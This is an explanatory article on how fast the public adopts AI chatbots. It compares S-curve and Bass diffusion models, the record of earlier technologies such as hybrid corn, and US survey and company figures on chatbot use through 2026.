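# How Fast the Public Takes Up AI: Forecasts, Chatbot Use and the Record of Earlier Technologies

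## What does it mean to forecast the adoption of AI?

A forecast of AI adoption is a prediction of how quickly people and organizations will start to use artificial intelligence. People have made such predictions for decades, often by analogy with electricity, the telephone or the computer, which all spread slowly. There was little to check these predictions against until generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, reached the general public.

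It did so mainly through chatbots, programs that answer requests written in ordinary language. The most important was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free "research preview" and stressed the conversational format, which lets a user ask follow-up questions instead of starting over. Anyone with an OpenAI account could try it, and according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, co-founder Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible." Google, Microsoft and others now have their own chatbots.

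In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). But generative AI assisted only 6.3% of American work hours that spring, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on a quarterly survey of workers. In the Pew survey, 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Someone who predicted fast adoption and someone who predicted slow adoption could each cite one of these numbers as evidence that they were right.

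### Who counts as a user

Adoption means that a person or firm starts to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, call it "the dynamic consequence of adoption", the combined result of individual decisions. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* gave the field much of its vocabulary, put more weight on communication. His definition, quoted in Miller's *Rogers' Innovation Diffusion Theory (1962, 1995)*, is that an innovation diffuses as the members of a social system communicate about it through particular channels over time.

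Rogers also defined adoption strictly, as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available," according to a summary from EBSCO, a research database company. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never used it again does not meet that definition, though many surveys count that person as an adopter.

If 60 of a town's 100 adults have ever tried a chatbot, 40 used one this week and 15 use one every day, the town's adoption rate could correctly be reported as 60%, 40% or 15%. The share who have ever used a chatbot cannot fall unless people die or move away. If everyone stopped using chatbots tomorrow, that share would still be 60% next year, while weekly and daily use would drop to zero. It would also stay at 60% if the number of daily users doubled to 30 but nobody new tried a chatbot.

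Real surveys show gaps of about this size. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had used generative AI in some context, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. The paper's abstract leads with the 51.8%, describing them as workers who "use GenAI for work," although the figure includes everyone who ever has. In the United States, a Gallup poll from February 2026 found that half of employees used AI at work at some point in a year, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

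All of these measure breadth of use, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all (economists call this the extensive margin), though they differ in how strictly they define "use". Depth of use, or the intensive margin, is how much the adopters use it. Comin and Mestieri explain the difference with credit cards. The number of card transactions per person equals the fraction of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. A count of cardholders captures only the first factor. Similarly, the traditional measures count a company in which one employee uses a new machine the same as a company in which everybody does.

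Suppose that all 100 adults in the town work 40 hours a week, and that the forty weekly users each get help from a chatbot for six of those hours. That makes 240 assisted hours out of 4,000, or 6%. So 60% of the town's adults can have used a chatbot while chatbots assist 6% of its work. The American figures are compatible in the same way. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the pattern across US occupations as "widespread" and "shallow."

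Adoption figures also depend on who is counted. The 49% in the Pew survey is a share of all US adults. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% for May 2026, only three months later. Some of that difference may be growth, but the higher figure comes from a survey of people aged 18 to 64, and roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots. That survey also asked a broader question, about generative AI in general.

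The gap between firms and workers is even larger. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts adoption near the end of 2025 at about 18% of firms and about 41% of workers. Part of the gap arises because a large firm and a corner shop each count once among firms, and part probably comes from workers who use chatbots without any decision by their employer. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds a correlation of 0.86 between the share of workers who use AI and the share of enterprises that do, across 303 combinations of industry and country. Industries and countries that rank high on one measure therefore tend to rank high on the other, but the levels differ, so a forecast about firms needs data on firms. The same study notes that researchers have no agreed measure of workers' use of generative AI, and that its own survey question covers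 only the breadth of use.

Acceptance means approving of a technology or trusting it, and people can use a technology every day without accepting it. Twenty-five of the town's forty weekly users might think chatbots are bad for the town. They might use them because an employer insists, or because chatbots save time and everyone else has one. The Pew question is an imperfect measure of acceptance because it is about the effect people expect AI to have, and a person can expect AI to do harm and still trust it to work on a spreadsheet. When someone writes that society will be slow to accept AI, it is often unclear whether they mean that people won't use it or that they won't like it.

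### Where the clock starts and stops

Anyone who makes a claim about the speed of adoption is describing the time between two events and needs to specify both. For a technology like the chatbot, there are at least six events to choose from.

The first is invention, which is hard to date. Google researchers described the transformer, the type of neural network on which ChatGPT runs, in 2017, but one could also pick an earlier or a later step. The first mass-market product is easier to date, and most people would choose ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Dating wide use requires choosing a share of the population and deciding what counts as use. If the share is half of US adults and any use at all counts, the Pew survey puts the date around the start of 2026. Heavy use needs a threshold too, and if that is a quarter of all work hours, AI has not reached it. Public approval has not arrived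 either, if it means that more people expect good from AI than harm. The last date is when binding rules come into force, which varies by country and can be well after a legislature has passed the law.

These dates need not come in that order. Rules can precede wide use, and approval may never come. Three lags between these dates matter most for the history of AI. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's arrival and its use by a stated share of a population. An acceptance lag is how long approval or trust trails use. A regulatory lag is the time from wide use until the first binding rules take effect.

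Writers do not always measure adoption from the same starting point, and the choice can affect the result more than anything else. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, count from each technology's first mass-market product, and on that basis they find that American workers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper covering 31 technologies in 139 countries, reports an average adoption lag of 41 years. That lag runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, which may come long before most people there have used it. It therefore should not be compared with the just over three years between ChatGPT's launch and when about half of American adults used some chatbot.

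Comin and Mestieri describe another lag, the "usage lag", which concerns the depth of adoption. It is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as some other country does now. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, so its usage lag was 13 years. The usage lag doesn't measure how long either country took to reach that level.

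Some of the best-known arguments about the pace of AI depend on distinguishing such stages. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from innovation, meaning products and applications, and both of these from adoption and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion occurs when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Any of these steps can happen quickly while the next is slow.

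Two forecasters can give very different dates and both be right if they are forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. The economist could still be right if such a system appeared in 2030, because the researcher is predicting when it will first exist and the economist is predicting when its major effects will show up in the labor market.

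The same applies to older predictions, which should be judged by evidence about what they predicted. If someone wrote in 2015 that people would need twenty years to trust AI, ChatGPT's user numbers do not refute it. Those numbers do count against a prediction that people would need twenty years to start using AI, even if opinion polls are negative.

### What a checkable forecast needs

A forecast is checkable if it specifies a quantity, a population, a date and a source that will settle it. Here is an invented example: "In the second quarter of 2028, at least 60% of employed US adults aged 18 to 64 will answer yes to the question 'Do you use Generative AI for your job?' in the Real-Time Population Survey." Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the answers to that question every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The figure was 45% in May 2026, so the forecast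 could easily turn out wrong. If the survey is still running in 2028, its results will show whether it did.

Between May and July 2026, senior executives in seven countries told surveyors what they expected their firms to do over the next three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on net, 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some. This forecast gives a figure for a known group by a set date, so repeating the survey in 2029 could show whether it was right.

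It also helps to attach a probability to a forecast. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance was more wrong than one who gave it 55%.

Even a well-made forecast can be hard to judge if the survey it relies on changes its question. In August 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, "Have you ever used" one. In February 2026 it asked everyone, "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. The reported rise from 33% to 49% is far too large to be the result of these changes, and the new wording probably makes it look smaller than it was. But a forecaster who had predicted 50%, for example, could reasonably object to being scored on the new question.

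Few early statements about how slowly society would accept AI come close to passing this test. They usually don't specify a quantity, because "accept" and "adapt" could refer to use, approval or reorganized workplaces. They give the population as "society" and the date as "decades" or "a generation." They also don't name a source, but a writer in 2015 could hardly have done so. Pew didn't ask Americans whether they had used ChatGPT until July 2023, and the Real-Time Population Survey didn't begin to track generative AI until August 2024. The writer also may not have been thinking of anything like a chatbot. In 2026, when Americans were asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% still named robots or science fiction.

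Some forecasts made since 2022 are still vague. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades," and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They say they did try to make predictions that could show whether AI behaves like earlier technologies. But testing their main claim would still require deciding which effects count as transformative and waiting a long time to see when they occur.

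Precise questions also have a drawback. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms need concrete criteria to resolve a question about artificial general intelligence, and that these criteria narrow what is being forecast. The narrower version is easier to achieve, so the predicted dates are probably too early for the broader thing that people care about. Wording affects experts' forecasts too. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions sound nearly the same to an outsider.

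Vague predictions are often about something bigger than precise ones, so it would be wrong to discard them all. A reader can choose a measure for them afterwards, but whether they look right then depends mostly on that choice. For example, "People will take up AI slowly" looks wrong when measured by the share of adults who use chatbots, but a good deal better when measured by the share of work hours that AI assists.

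## How do diffusion models predict the spread of a technology?

Most formal methods of forecasting adoption use the S-curve, the path that new technologies usually follow. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a ceiling, which is the share of the population that ends up adopting. A few early observations usually aren't enough to predict the rest of the curve, because they contain very little information about the ceiling.

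### Corn, coal and the S-curve

The classic study is about corn. Hybrid corn comes from crossing genetically different plants, and American farmers began to buy the seed in quantity in the 1930s, much earlier in some states than in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrids in each area:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

F(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, b is the slope, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate is b × F × (1 − F/K), which explains the S shape. Growth is slow at the start because there are few adopters to learn from, fastest at half the ceiling, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt.

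Griliches could now describe each area's history with three numbers (when the switch began, how fast it went and where it stopped), and he found that profit explained most of the differences. Griliches's *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) reports that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, which meant many more bushels on good Iowa land than on poor land. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama didn't reach that level until after 1948. One reason for the delay was that breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good southern ones began to appear only in the mid-1940s. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100% hybrid, but the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrid seed did not pay on their poorer land.

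Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) found a similar pattern among firms. Mansfield studied how twelve innovations spread in the coal, steel, brewing and railroad industries. The more firms had already installed a new machine, the more likely the rest were to adopt it. They adopted it faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it required a larger investment. It took between about one and fifteen years for half of the firms to adopt an innovation, with an average of just under eight.

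### How chatbots score on Rogers's five attributes

Profit does little to explain why a person tries a chatbot at home. Rogers offered a broader explanation, that how fast an innovation spreads depends largely on how potential adopters perceive five of its attributes.

Relative advantage is how much better an innovation seems than what it replaces. Chatbots have a fairly good claim to it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of US adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. But six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, so the advantage is not obvious to everyone.

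Compatibility is how well a technology fits people's values, habits and needs. AI is moderately compatible. Anyone who uses a search engine already types questions into a box, but roughly seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure.

Complexity is the one attribute that slows adoption, and chatbots are fairly simple to use because the user writes ordinary sentences. Fewer than a third of non-users said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason they didn't use one.

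Trialability is how easily people can try a technology before committing to it. A chatbot on a free website scores about as high as possible. Observability, the extent to which other people can see the results, is less clear. Users often share chatbots' answers, but people may never find out that a colleague drafted a memo with ChatGPT.

Chatbots score best on trialability and complexity, which makes them easy to use for the first time but does much less to make people rely on them. Rogers's scheme therefore fits a technology that half of adults use but that assists only a small share of work hours.

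This would have been harder to get right in advance. Rogers estimated that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread, but researchers have often measured the attributes afterward, when everyone knew which innovations had succeeded. An innovation with a high score can still fail to spread. The Dvorak keyboard of 1932, one of Rogers's examples, was supposed to be far more efficient than the standard layout, but it never caught on. The attributes also don't predict when an innovation will spread.

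### The Bass model

For dates, forecasters usually start from a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many descendants. The original is one line:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is now the fraction of *eventual* adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that fraction grows. The left side is therefore the chance per year that an eventual adopter who hasn't yet adopted does so at time t. On the right, p is a constant that represents outside influence, such as advertising and news reports, and qF(t) represents imitation, which grows with the number of adopters.

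Commonly used values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. Textbooks credit these averages to *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. With these values, eventual adopters take up the technology at a rate of 3% a year at launch, when there is nobody to imitate. Once half of them have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year.

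The number of new adopters still has to peak at some point, because the pool of people who haven't adopted keeps shrinking. Rearranging the equation gives f = (1 − F)(p + qF), which is largest when F = (q − p)/2q. That is 0.35/0.76, or 46% of eventual adopters. Solving the equation for time gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

and puts the peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years after launch. The same formula gives 15% of eventual adopters after three years and 81% after ten. To turn these fractions into a number of people, the forecaster multiplies by the total number of eventual adopters, usually written m, which is the ceiling again.

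If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve. But then a technology with no users never gets any, so a logistic curve has to start with some adopters.

The q in the equation can represent more than word of mouth, although most researchers long read it that way. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) point out in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* that the equation only requires adoption to become more likely as adopters accumulate. That could happen because a product becomes more useful when more people have it, like the telephone, or because people copy those whose status they want. A rival explanation is that sales will follow an S-curve without any imitation if a product's price falls steadily and incomes are spread out in the usual way, with many modest ones and a few very high ones.

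An adoption curve alone can't show whether a technology spreads through imitation or because of differences between people. If imitation drives adoption, today's non-users of chatbots mostly need more friends who use them. But if differences between people explain it, many non-users may have little use for a chatbot, and their friends' enthusiasm won't change that.

### Why early forecasts fail

An earlier Pew survey found that 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT in February 2024, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% had in February 2026. A forecaster who has chosen a ceiling can draw a logistic curve from these two observations. If F is the share of adults who have used ChatGPT and K is the ceiling, ln(F/(K − F)) rises in a straight line over time, so the forecaster calculates it at both dates and extends the line. With a ceiling of 100%, it rises from −1.21 to −0.24, a slope of 0.48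 per year. With a ceiling of 60%, it rises from −0.48 to 1.01, a slope of 0.74 per year.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% | Pew's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Early 2025 | 32.6% | 34.0% | 34% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| February 2027 | 56% | 51% | |
| February 2028 | 67% | 55% | |
| Mid-2029 | 80% | 58% | |

The two curves differ by only 1.4 points in early 2025 but by 22 points in mid-2029. By then, nearly everyone under 65 probably uses ChatGPT on one curve, while growth has practically stopped on the other.

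Pew's 34% for early 2025 falls on the lower curve, and 60% is the ceiling that best fits the three figures. This is weak evidence, though, because the best-fitting ceiling would be 80% if Pew had found 33% that year and 53% if it had found 35%. Even a perfectly random sample of 5,119 people, the size of the 2026 survey, has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

Pew also reworded its ChatGPT question in 2026, which is an equally serious problem because the 44% probably misses some people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. If the old question would have produced 48% in 2026, the curve redrawn through that point passes through 34% in early 2025 with a ceiling of 100%, and through 37% with a ceiling of 60%. A four-point correction is enough to reverse which ceiling appears to fit better.

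Both curves also fail when extended backwards, because they put ChatGPT use at 12 to 14% of American adults on the day OpenAI released it. The Bass model starts from zero, but with a ceiling of 100% it predicts that imitation will raise the rate at which remaining non-users take up ChatGPT. That rate instead fell from about 20% a year in the first fourteen months to about 15% a year over the next two years. The new wording may account for some or all of the drop, but either way the Pew figures don't show the slow beginning of an S-curve.

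Researchers had the same problem with refrigerators and televisions. The standard way to fit the Bass model is nonlinear least squares, which Srinivasan and Mason proposed in 1986. It improved on earlier methods, particularly in showing how uncertain the estimates were, but the estimates were still limited by the information in the data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that the estimated ceiling on adoption was often suspiciously close to the last observed level, so a technology seemed to have nearly finished spreading whenever the data ended.

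They refitted the model to twelve innovations as later data came in. On average, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a 5% rise in the estimated ceiling and a 10% fall in q. To see whether the model was wrong for those products, they generated artificial data from the Bass model itself, added noise, and tried to recover the values they had put in. The estimates drifted in the same way, and under realistic conditions the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. When they tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the estimates moved around even more.

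Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can go in either direction, depending on whether the real adoption curve is more lopsided to the left or to the right than the Bass model allows. Forecasters can't tell which until the curve is mostly complete, so they can't correct for the drift by adding a fifth to every early ceiling. According to a set of marketing lecture notes, *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, stable estimates require data that include the peak, and a forecaster who has those data no longer needs the model.

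People still make such fits, sometimes with a warning. In 2025 Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated data from Ramp, a corporate card company, on the share of American businesses that pay for AI. The share was approaching 40%, and an S-curve that Epoch AI described as naive projected that it would reach about 80% by 2028. A curve fitted at that stage has the same problem with its ceiling as the curves in the table.

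Forecasters could instead estimate the ceiling by asking people who haven't adopted whether they expect to. In the 2026 Pew survey, 5% of those who don't use any chatbot thought it highly likely that they would within a year, and 16% somewhat likely. If all of them did, use of any chatbot would rise from 49% to about 60%. But the question covered only the next year, so this is a forecast for early 2027, not a ceiling. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, also explain that such answers are unreliable for new products because many people don't know what they will do until they hear how others got on.

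### Forecasting by analogy

The other option is to use the adoption curve of an earlier product. In the 1990s, managers forecasting subscriptions to satellite television had to decide whether it would spread more like color television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and they chose cable. The forecasts looked promising, but they could be tested against only five later observations.

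Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran ran a much larger test in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (2013). They fitted Bass curves to 23 electronic products from before 1995, including videocassette players, fax machines and early cell phones, and used those curves to forecast yearly US sales of 21 later products. They also made forecasting easier by supplying a ceiling estimated from each new product's actual sales, which no real forecaster would have.

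The errors were still large. Forecasts that averaged the p and q of several earlier products missed by around 50% of the new product's average yearly sales. Choosing the single most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Published averages of p and q did worst, with errors of 69% for one set and 103% for another, which is a reason to distrust the 6.2 years in the example above. Even with the best possible analogy for each product, the average error would have been 30%. For smartphones it would have been 45%, although a Bass curve fitted afterwards to the real sales was off by only 2%.

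Imitation had become stronger, which was part of the problem. After adjusting for the amount of data, the imitation coefficient q was on average 0.485 higher for the later products, possibly because of the internet or because prices were falling faster. Adding that much to the typical q of 0.38 would move the peak from 6.2 years after launch to 3.8.

The test measured sales, which include second televisions and replacements, so forecasts of first adoption might be somewhat more accurate. Forecasts for something really new, though, are probably worse. In a 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues suggest that analogies may be inadvisable for radical innovations. They also warn of survivor bias, because only products that succeeded have a sales history long enough to copy.

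ChatGPT spread much faster than the trend for earlier technologies implied. Epoch AI looked at how long household technologies such as electricity and the microwave took to spread, and extended the trend to 2022. On that trend, a technology launched in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of the population and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates from web traffic that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. Comparing households with individuals is a bit rough, but that can't explain a gap this large.

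Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, offer a sensible compromise between borrowing a curve and fitting one. They start with the whole range of values found among earlier products and revise it as sales data for the new product arrive. The forecast is appropriately vague at first, and its usefulness still depends on whether the sample includes anything like the new product.

### The wait before takeoff

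All of these methods need a starting date, but many products sell little for years after launch. Golder and Tellis (1997) found in *Will It Ever Fly?* that sales of household durables tend to stay low and then jump, by more than 400% on average, in what they call the takeoff. Products from after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off, and older ones took 18. At takeoff, the average postwar product had reached only 1.7% of its market, and its price had fallen to 63% of the original.

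By the fifth year of such a product's life, a forecaster would have seen only low sales. Golder and Tellis tried to predict the takeoff from prices and market penetration, and their model's one-year-ahead predictions were off by 1.2 years on average. A forecast one year ahead is useful to a manufacturer, but it is too short for anyone who wants to know about the next decade.

They also noticed that diffusion researchers often use data only from the takeoff onwards. If the typical p and q come from such data, the Bass model's dates count from takeoff rather than launch. The peak would then arrive 6.2 years after takeoff, or about twelve years after launch for a postwar product with an average wait before takeoff.

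ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, with no visible slow period beforehand. That period may have come earlier, with products that few people outside the field noticed. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argue that sales start low because the first commercial versions of an innovation are primitive, and take off once new firms enter and quality improves. Language models fit that description quite well. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, since 2020, mainly to software developers. Measuring from 2020 adds two years, as Epoch AI notes, but adoption is still faster than the historical trend.

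### What the models leave out

The basic Bass and logistic models assume that a product doesn't change as it spreads. Hybrid corn did change, and Griliches warned that the ceiling on adoption would move as breeders produced better hybrids, although a constant ceiling fitted most areas well. Chatbots have changed far more in four years than corn seed did in twenty. Many non-users told Pew that they stay away because chatbots may be inaccurate. If that is their real reason, the ceiling depends on how accurate future chatbots are, which can't be estimated from data on past adoption.

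Some versions of the Bass model allow for change. Langrené and colleagues describe one in which each new generation of a product attracts new buyers and takes customers from the last, and another in which adopters can quit. These additions require estimating more quantities from the same few data points.

The models also assume that people decide to adopt a technology, but AI increasingly arrives inside software they already have. Six in ten US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, and another one in ten weren't sure whether they did. Hardly any of them can have sought out the summaries, imitated a neighbor or weighed the relative advantage, because the summaries appeared in their ordinary searches. A company with hundreds of millions of users can produce a jump like that in a week, and no one could predict it from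 p, q or the earlier adoption figures.

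## How many people use AI chatbots, and how often?

More than a billion people now use AI chatbots. About half of American adults used them in early 2026, and surveys that May put the share nearer two-thirds. Estimates of daily use vary much more. Of two careful surveys less than two weeks apart, one found that 24% of American adults used AI daily or nearly daily, and the other found 8%. Much of that gap probably comes from how the two questions divide up a week.

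### What the companies count

The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months comes from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not from OpenAI. In a note reported by Reuters in February 2023, they estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users that January, based on data from the web-traffic company Similarweb showing an average of about 13 million visitors a day. ChatGPT took up to eleven months to reach 100 million *weekly* users, a figure OpenAI announced in November 2023. The weekly measure is stricter, because someone who opens ChatGPT once a month counts as a monthly user every month but as a weekly user in only about one week out of four.

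By October 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion for September 2026, though that total may include people who use only the company's other products. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

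If OpenAI's totals are comparable, it gained about 365 million weekly users a year between late 2023 and late 2025, and about 400 million in the following year. Growth has slowed a lot in percentage terms, but the number of users added each year has not fallen.

A company's count does not depend on people's memories or on who agrees to answer a survey, and an eightfold rise in two years is too large to be measurement error. But companies count accounts or devices more easily than people. Someone with separate work and home accounts may be counted twice, while a family that shares an account is counted once. The headline totals also don't give users' ages or how long they spend with a chatbot. OpenAI's 1.2 billion and Gemini's 1 billion can't be added to give a total number of users, because many people use both and one figure is weekly while the other is monthly.

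### What American surveys find

Surveys are better at showing who uses chatbots and how often. Pew recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so people can't sign themselves up. Of the 5,119 adults who took the February 2026 survey, all but 189 answered online. Only about 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit answered, after refusals and dropouts at every stage. Pew weights the answers to match the population on many characteristics, including how often people use the internet, which matters a lot in a survey about chatbots.

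Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. They found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, including 4% who used them "almost constantly." Another 10% used them several times a week and 15% less often. Pew's series on ChatGPT use begins at 18% of adults in July 2023.

In 2025, NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran three surveys of between 1,090 and 1,245 adults each. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers the use of any AI for personal activities, not only chatbots. The share of adults who never used AI this way fell from 51% in April to 42% in August and 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from about 15% to 19% and then 21%. Most of the change came between April and August, and the later differences are small for samples of this size.

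The research group Epoch AI has run polls with the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos (2026) found that about half of 2,021 adults polled in March 2026 had used an AI service in the past week. A third of those users had done so on only one day, and 16% of them, or 8% of all adults, on six or seven days. On the day they used AI most, 62% of the users did only one or two quick tasks. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week had risen to 19% by August.

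Two other surveys found much more weekly use that spring. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (Edison Research at SSRS, 2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also reports 65% in May.

| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share of US adults | Daily or nearly daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | April 2025 | Any personal use of AI | 49% | 14–15% |
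| NORC | November 2025 | Any personal use of AI | 62% | 21% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | February 2026 | Weekly use of AI chatbots | 52% | |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Any use of AI chatbots | 49% | 24% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | AI services in the past week | 50% | 8% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | May 2026 | Weekly use of AI | 65% | |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Language models in the past week | 65% | |
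| Edelman | August 2026 | AI on at least six days a week | | 19% |

### Why the surveys disagree

In early 2026, Ipsos and Edison Research found that 50% and 52% of adults used chatbots weekly, slightly more than the 49% Pew found used them at all at about the same time. Weekly use should be well below total use, which also includes people who use chatbots less often. In Pew's survey, 15% of adults used chatbots less than several times a week, so weekly use was somewhere between 34% and 49%. Sampling error could account for a few points of the difference, but the surveys also counted different things.

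Ipsos showed people a list of AI services and asked which they had used. For brands that also appear inside other products, it then asked how they had used them, allowing several answers, which Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes as a way to verify the first answer. Of the people who said they had used Gemini, only 39% had typed a question on its website or app, while 47% had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results and 32% had used Gemini inside something like Gmail. Gemini's share of adults falls from 21% to about 8% if only people who went to the chatbot are counted. Only 21% of Meta AI's users had gone to its own site or app, and most had come across it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

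Whether a survey counts AI search summaries as AI use could change its result. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used a month of browsing records from 900 adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, around six in ten of them visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. A survey that counted all these people as AI users would have shown a majority using AI almost a year before Pew found that half of adults used chatbots. Leaving out search summaries may mean missing the most common way Americans encounter generative AI.

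The word "AI" causes similar trouble. Pew has asked since December 2022 how often people interact with AI. In that first survey, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 28% said they did so several times a day or more. By February 2026 the figure had risen only to 36%, although chatbot use had grown from almost nothing to half of adults. Many of the early respondents must have been thinking of other kinds of AI, such as voice assistants or recommendations, and Pew's surveys at the time described AI in terms of tasks like recognizing speech or pictures.

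Older people's answers seem especially sensitive to the wording of the question. In NORC's November 2025 survey, half of adults aged 60 and over said they used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally. Three months later, 23% of adults aged 65 and over and 42% of those aged 50 to 64 told Pew that they used chatbots. The age groups don't match exactly, but the gap is much larger than among adults under 30, where NORC found 73% and Pew 66%. Perhaps many older people read AI summaries or talk to a smart speaker, and count that as using AI but not as using a chatbot.

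Survey results also depend heavily on the period a question covers. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States about standalone systems such as ChatGPT, which avoids most of the confusion over search. The share who had ever used one rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and the share who used one weekly rose from 18% to 34%. Among people who had ever used one, the share who did so weekly rose from 45% to 56%.

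To measure daily use, Pew asked chatbot users "about how often" they used one, while Ipsos asked how many days in the last week people had used AI. An office worker who uses ChatGPT from Monday to Friday could reasonably tell Pew "about once a day," but Ipsos would put the same person in the group for two to five days. That group made up about a quarter of all adults, so it could easily account for the whole difference between 8% and 24%. Some people may also overestimate their use when asked about it in general terms. Counting days in a particular week is probably more reliable, but six days is a strange cutoff for a tool that many people use at work.

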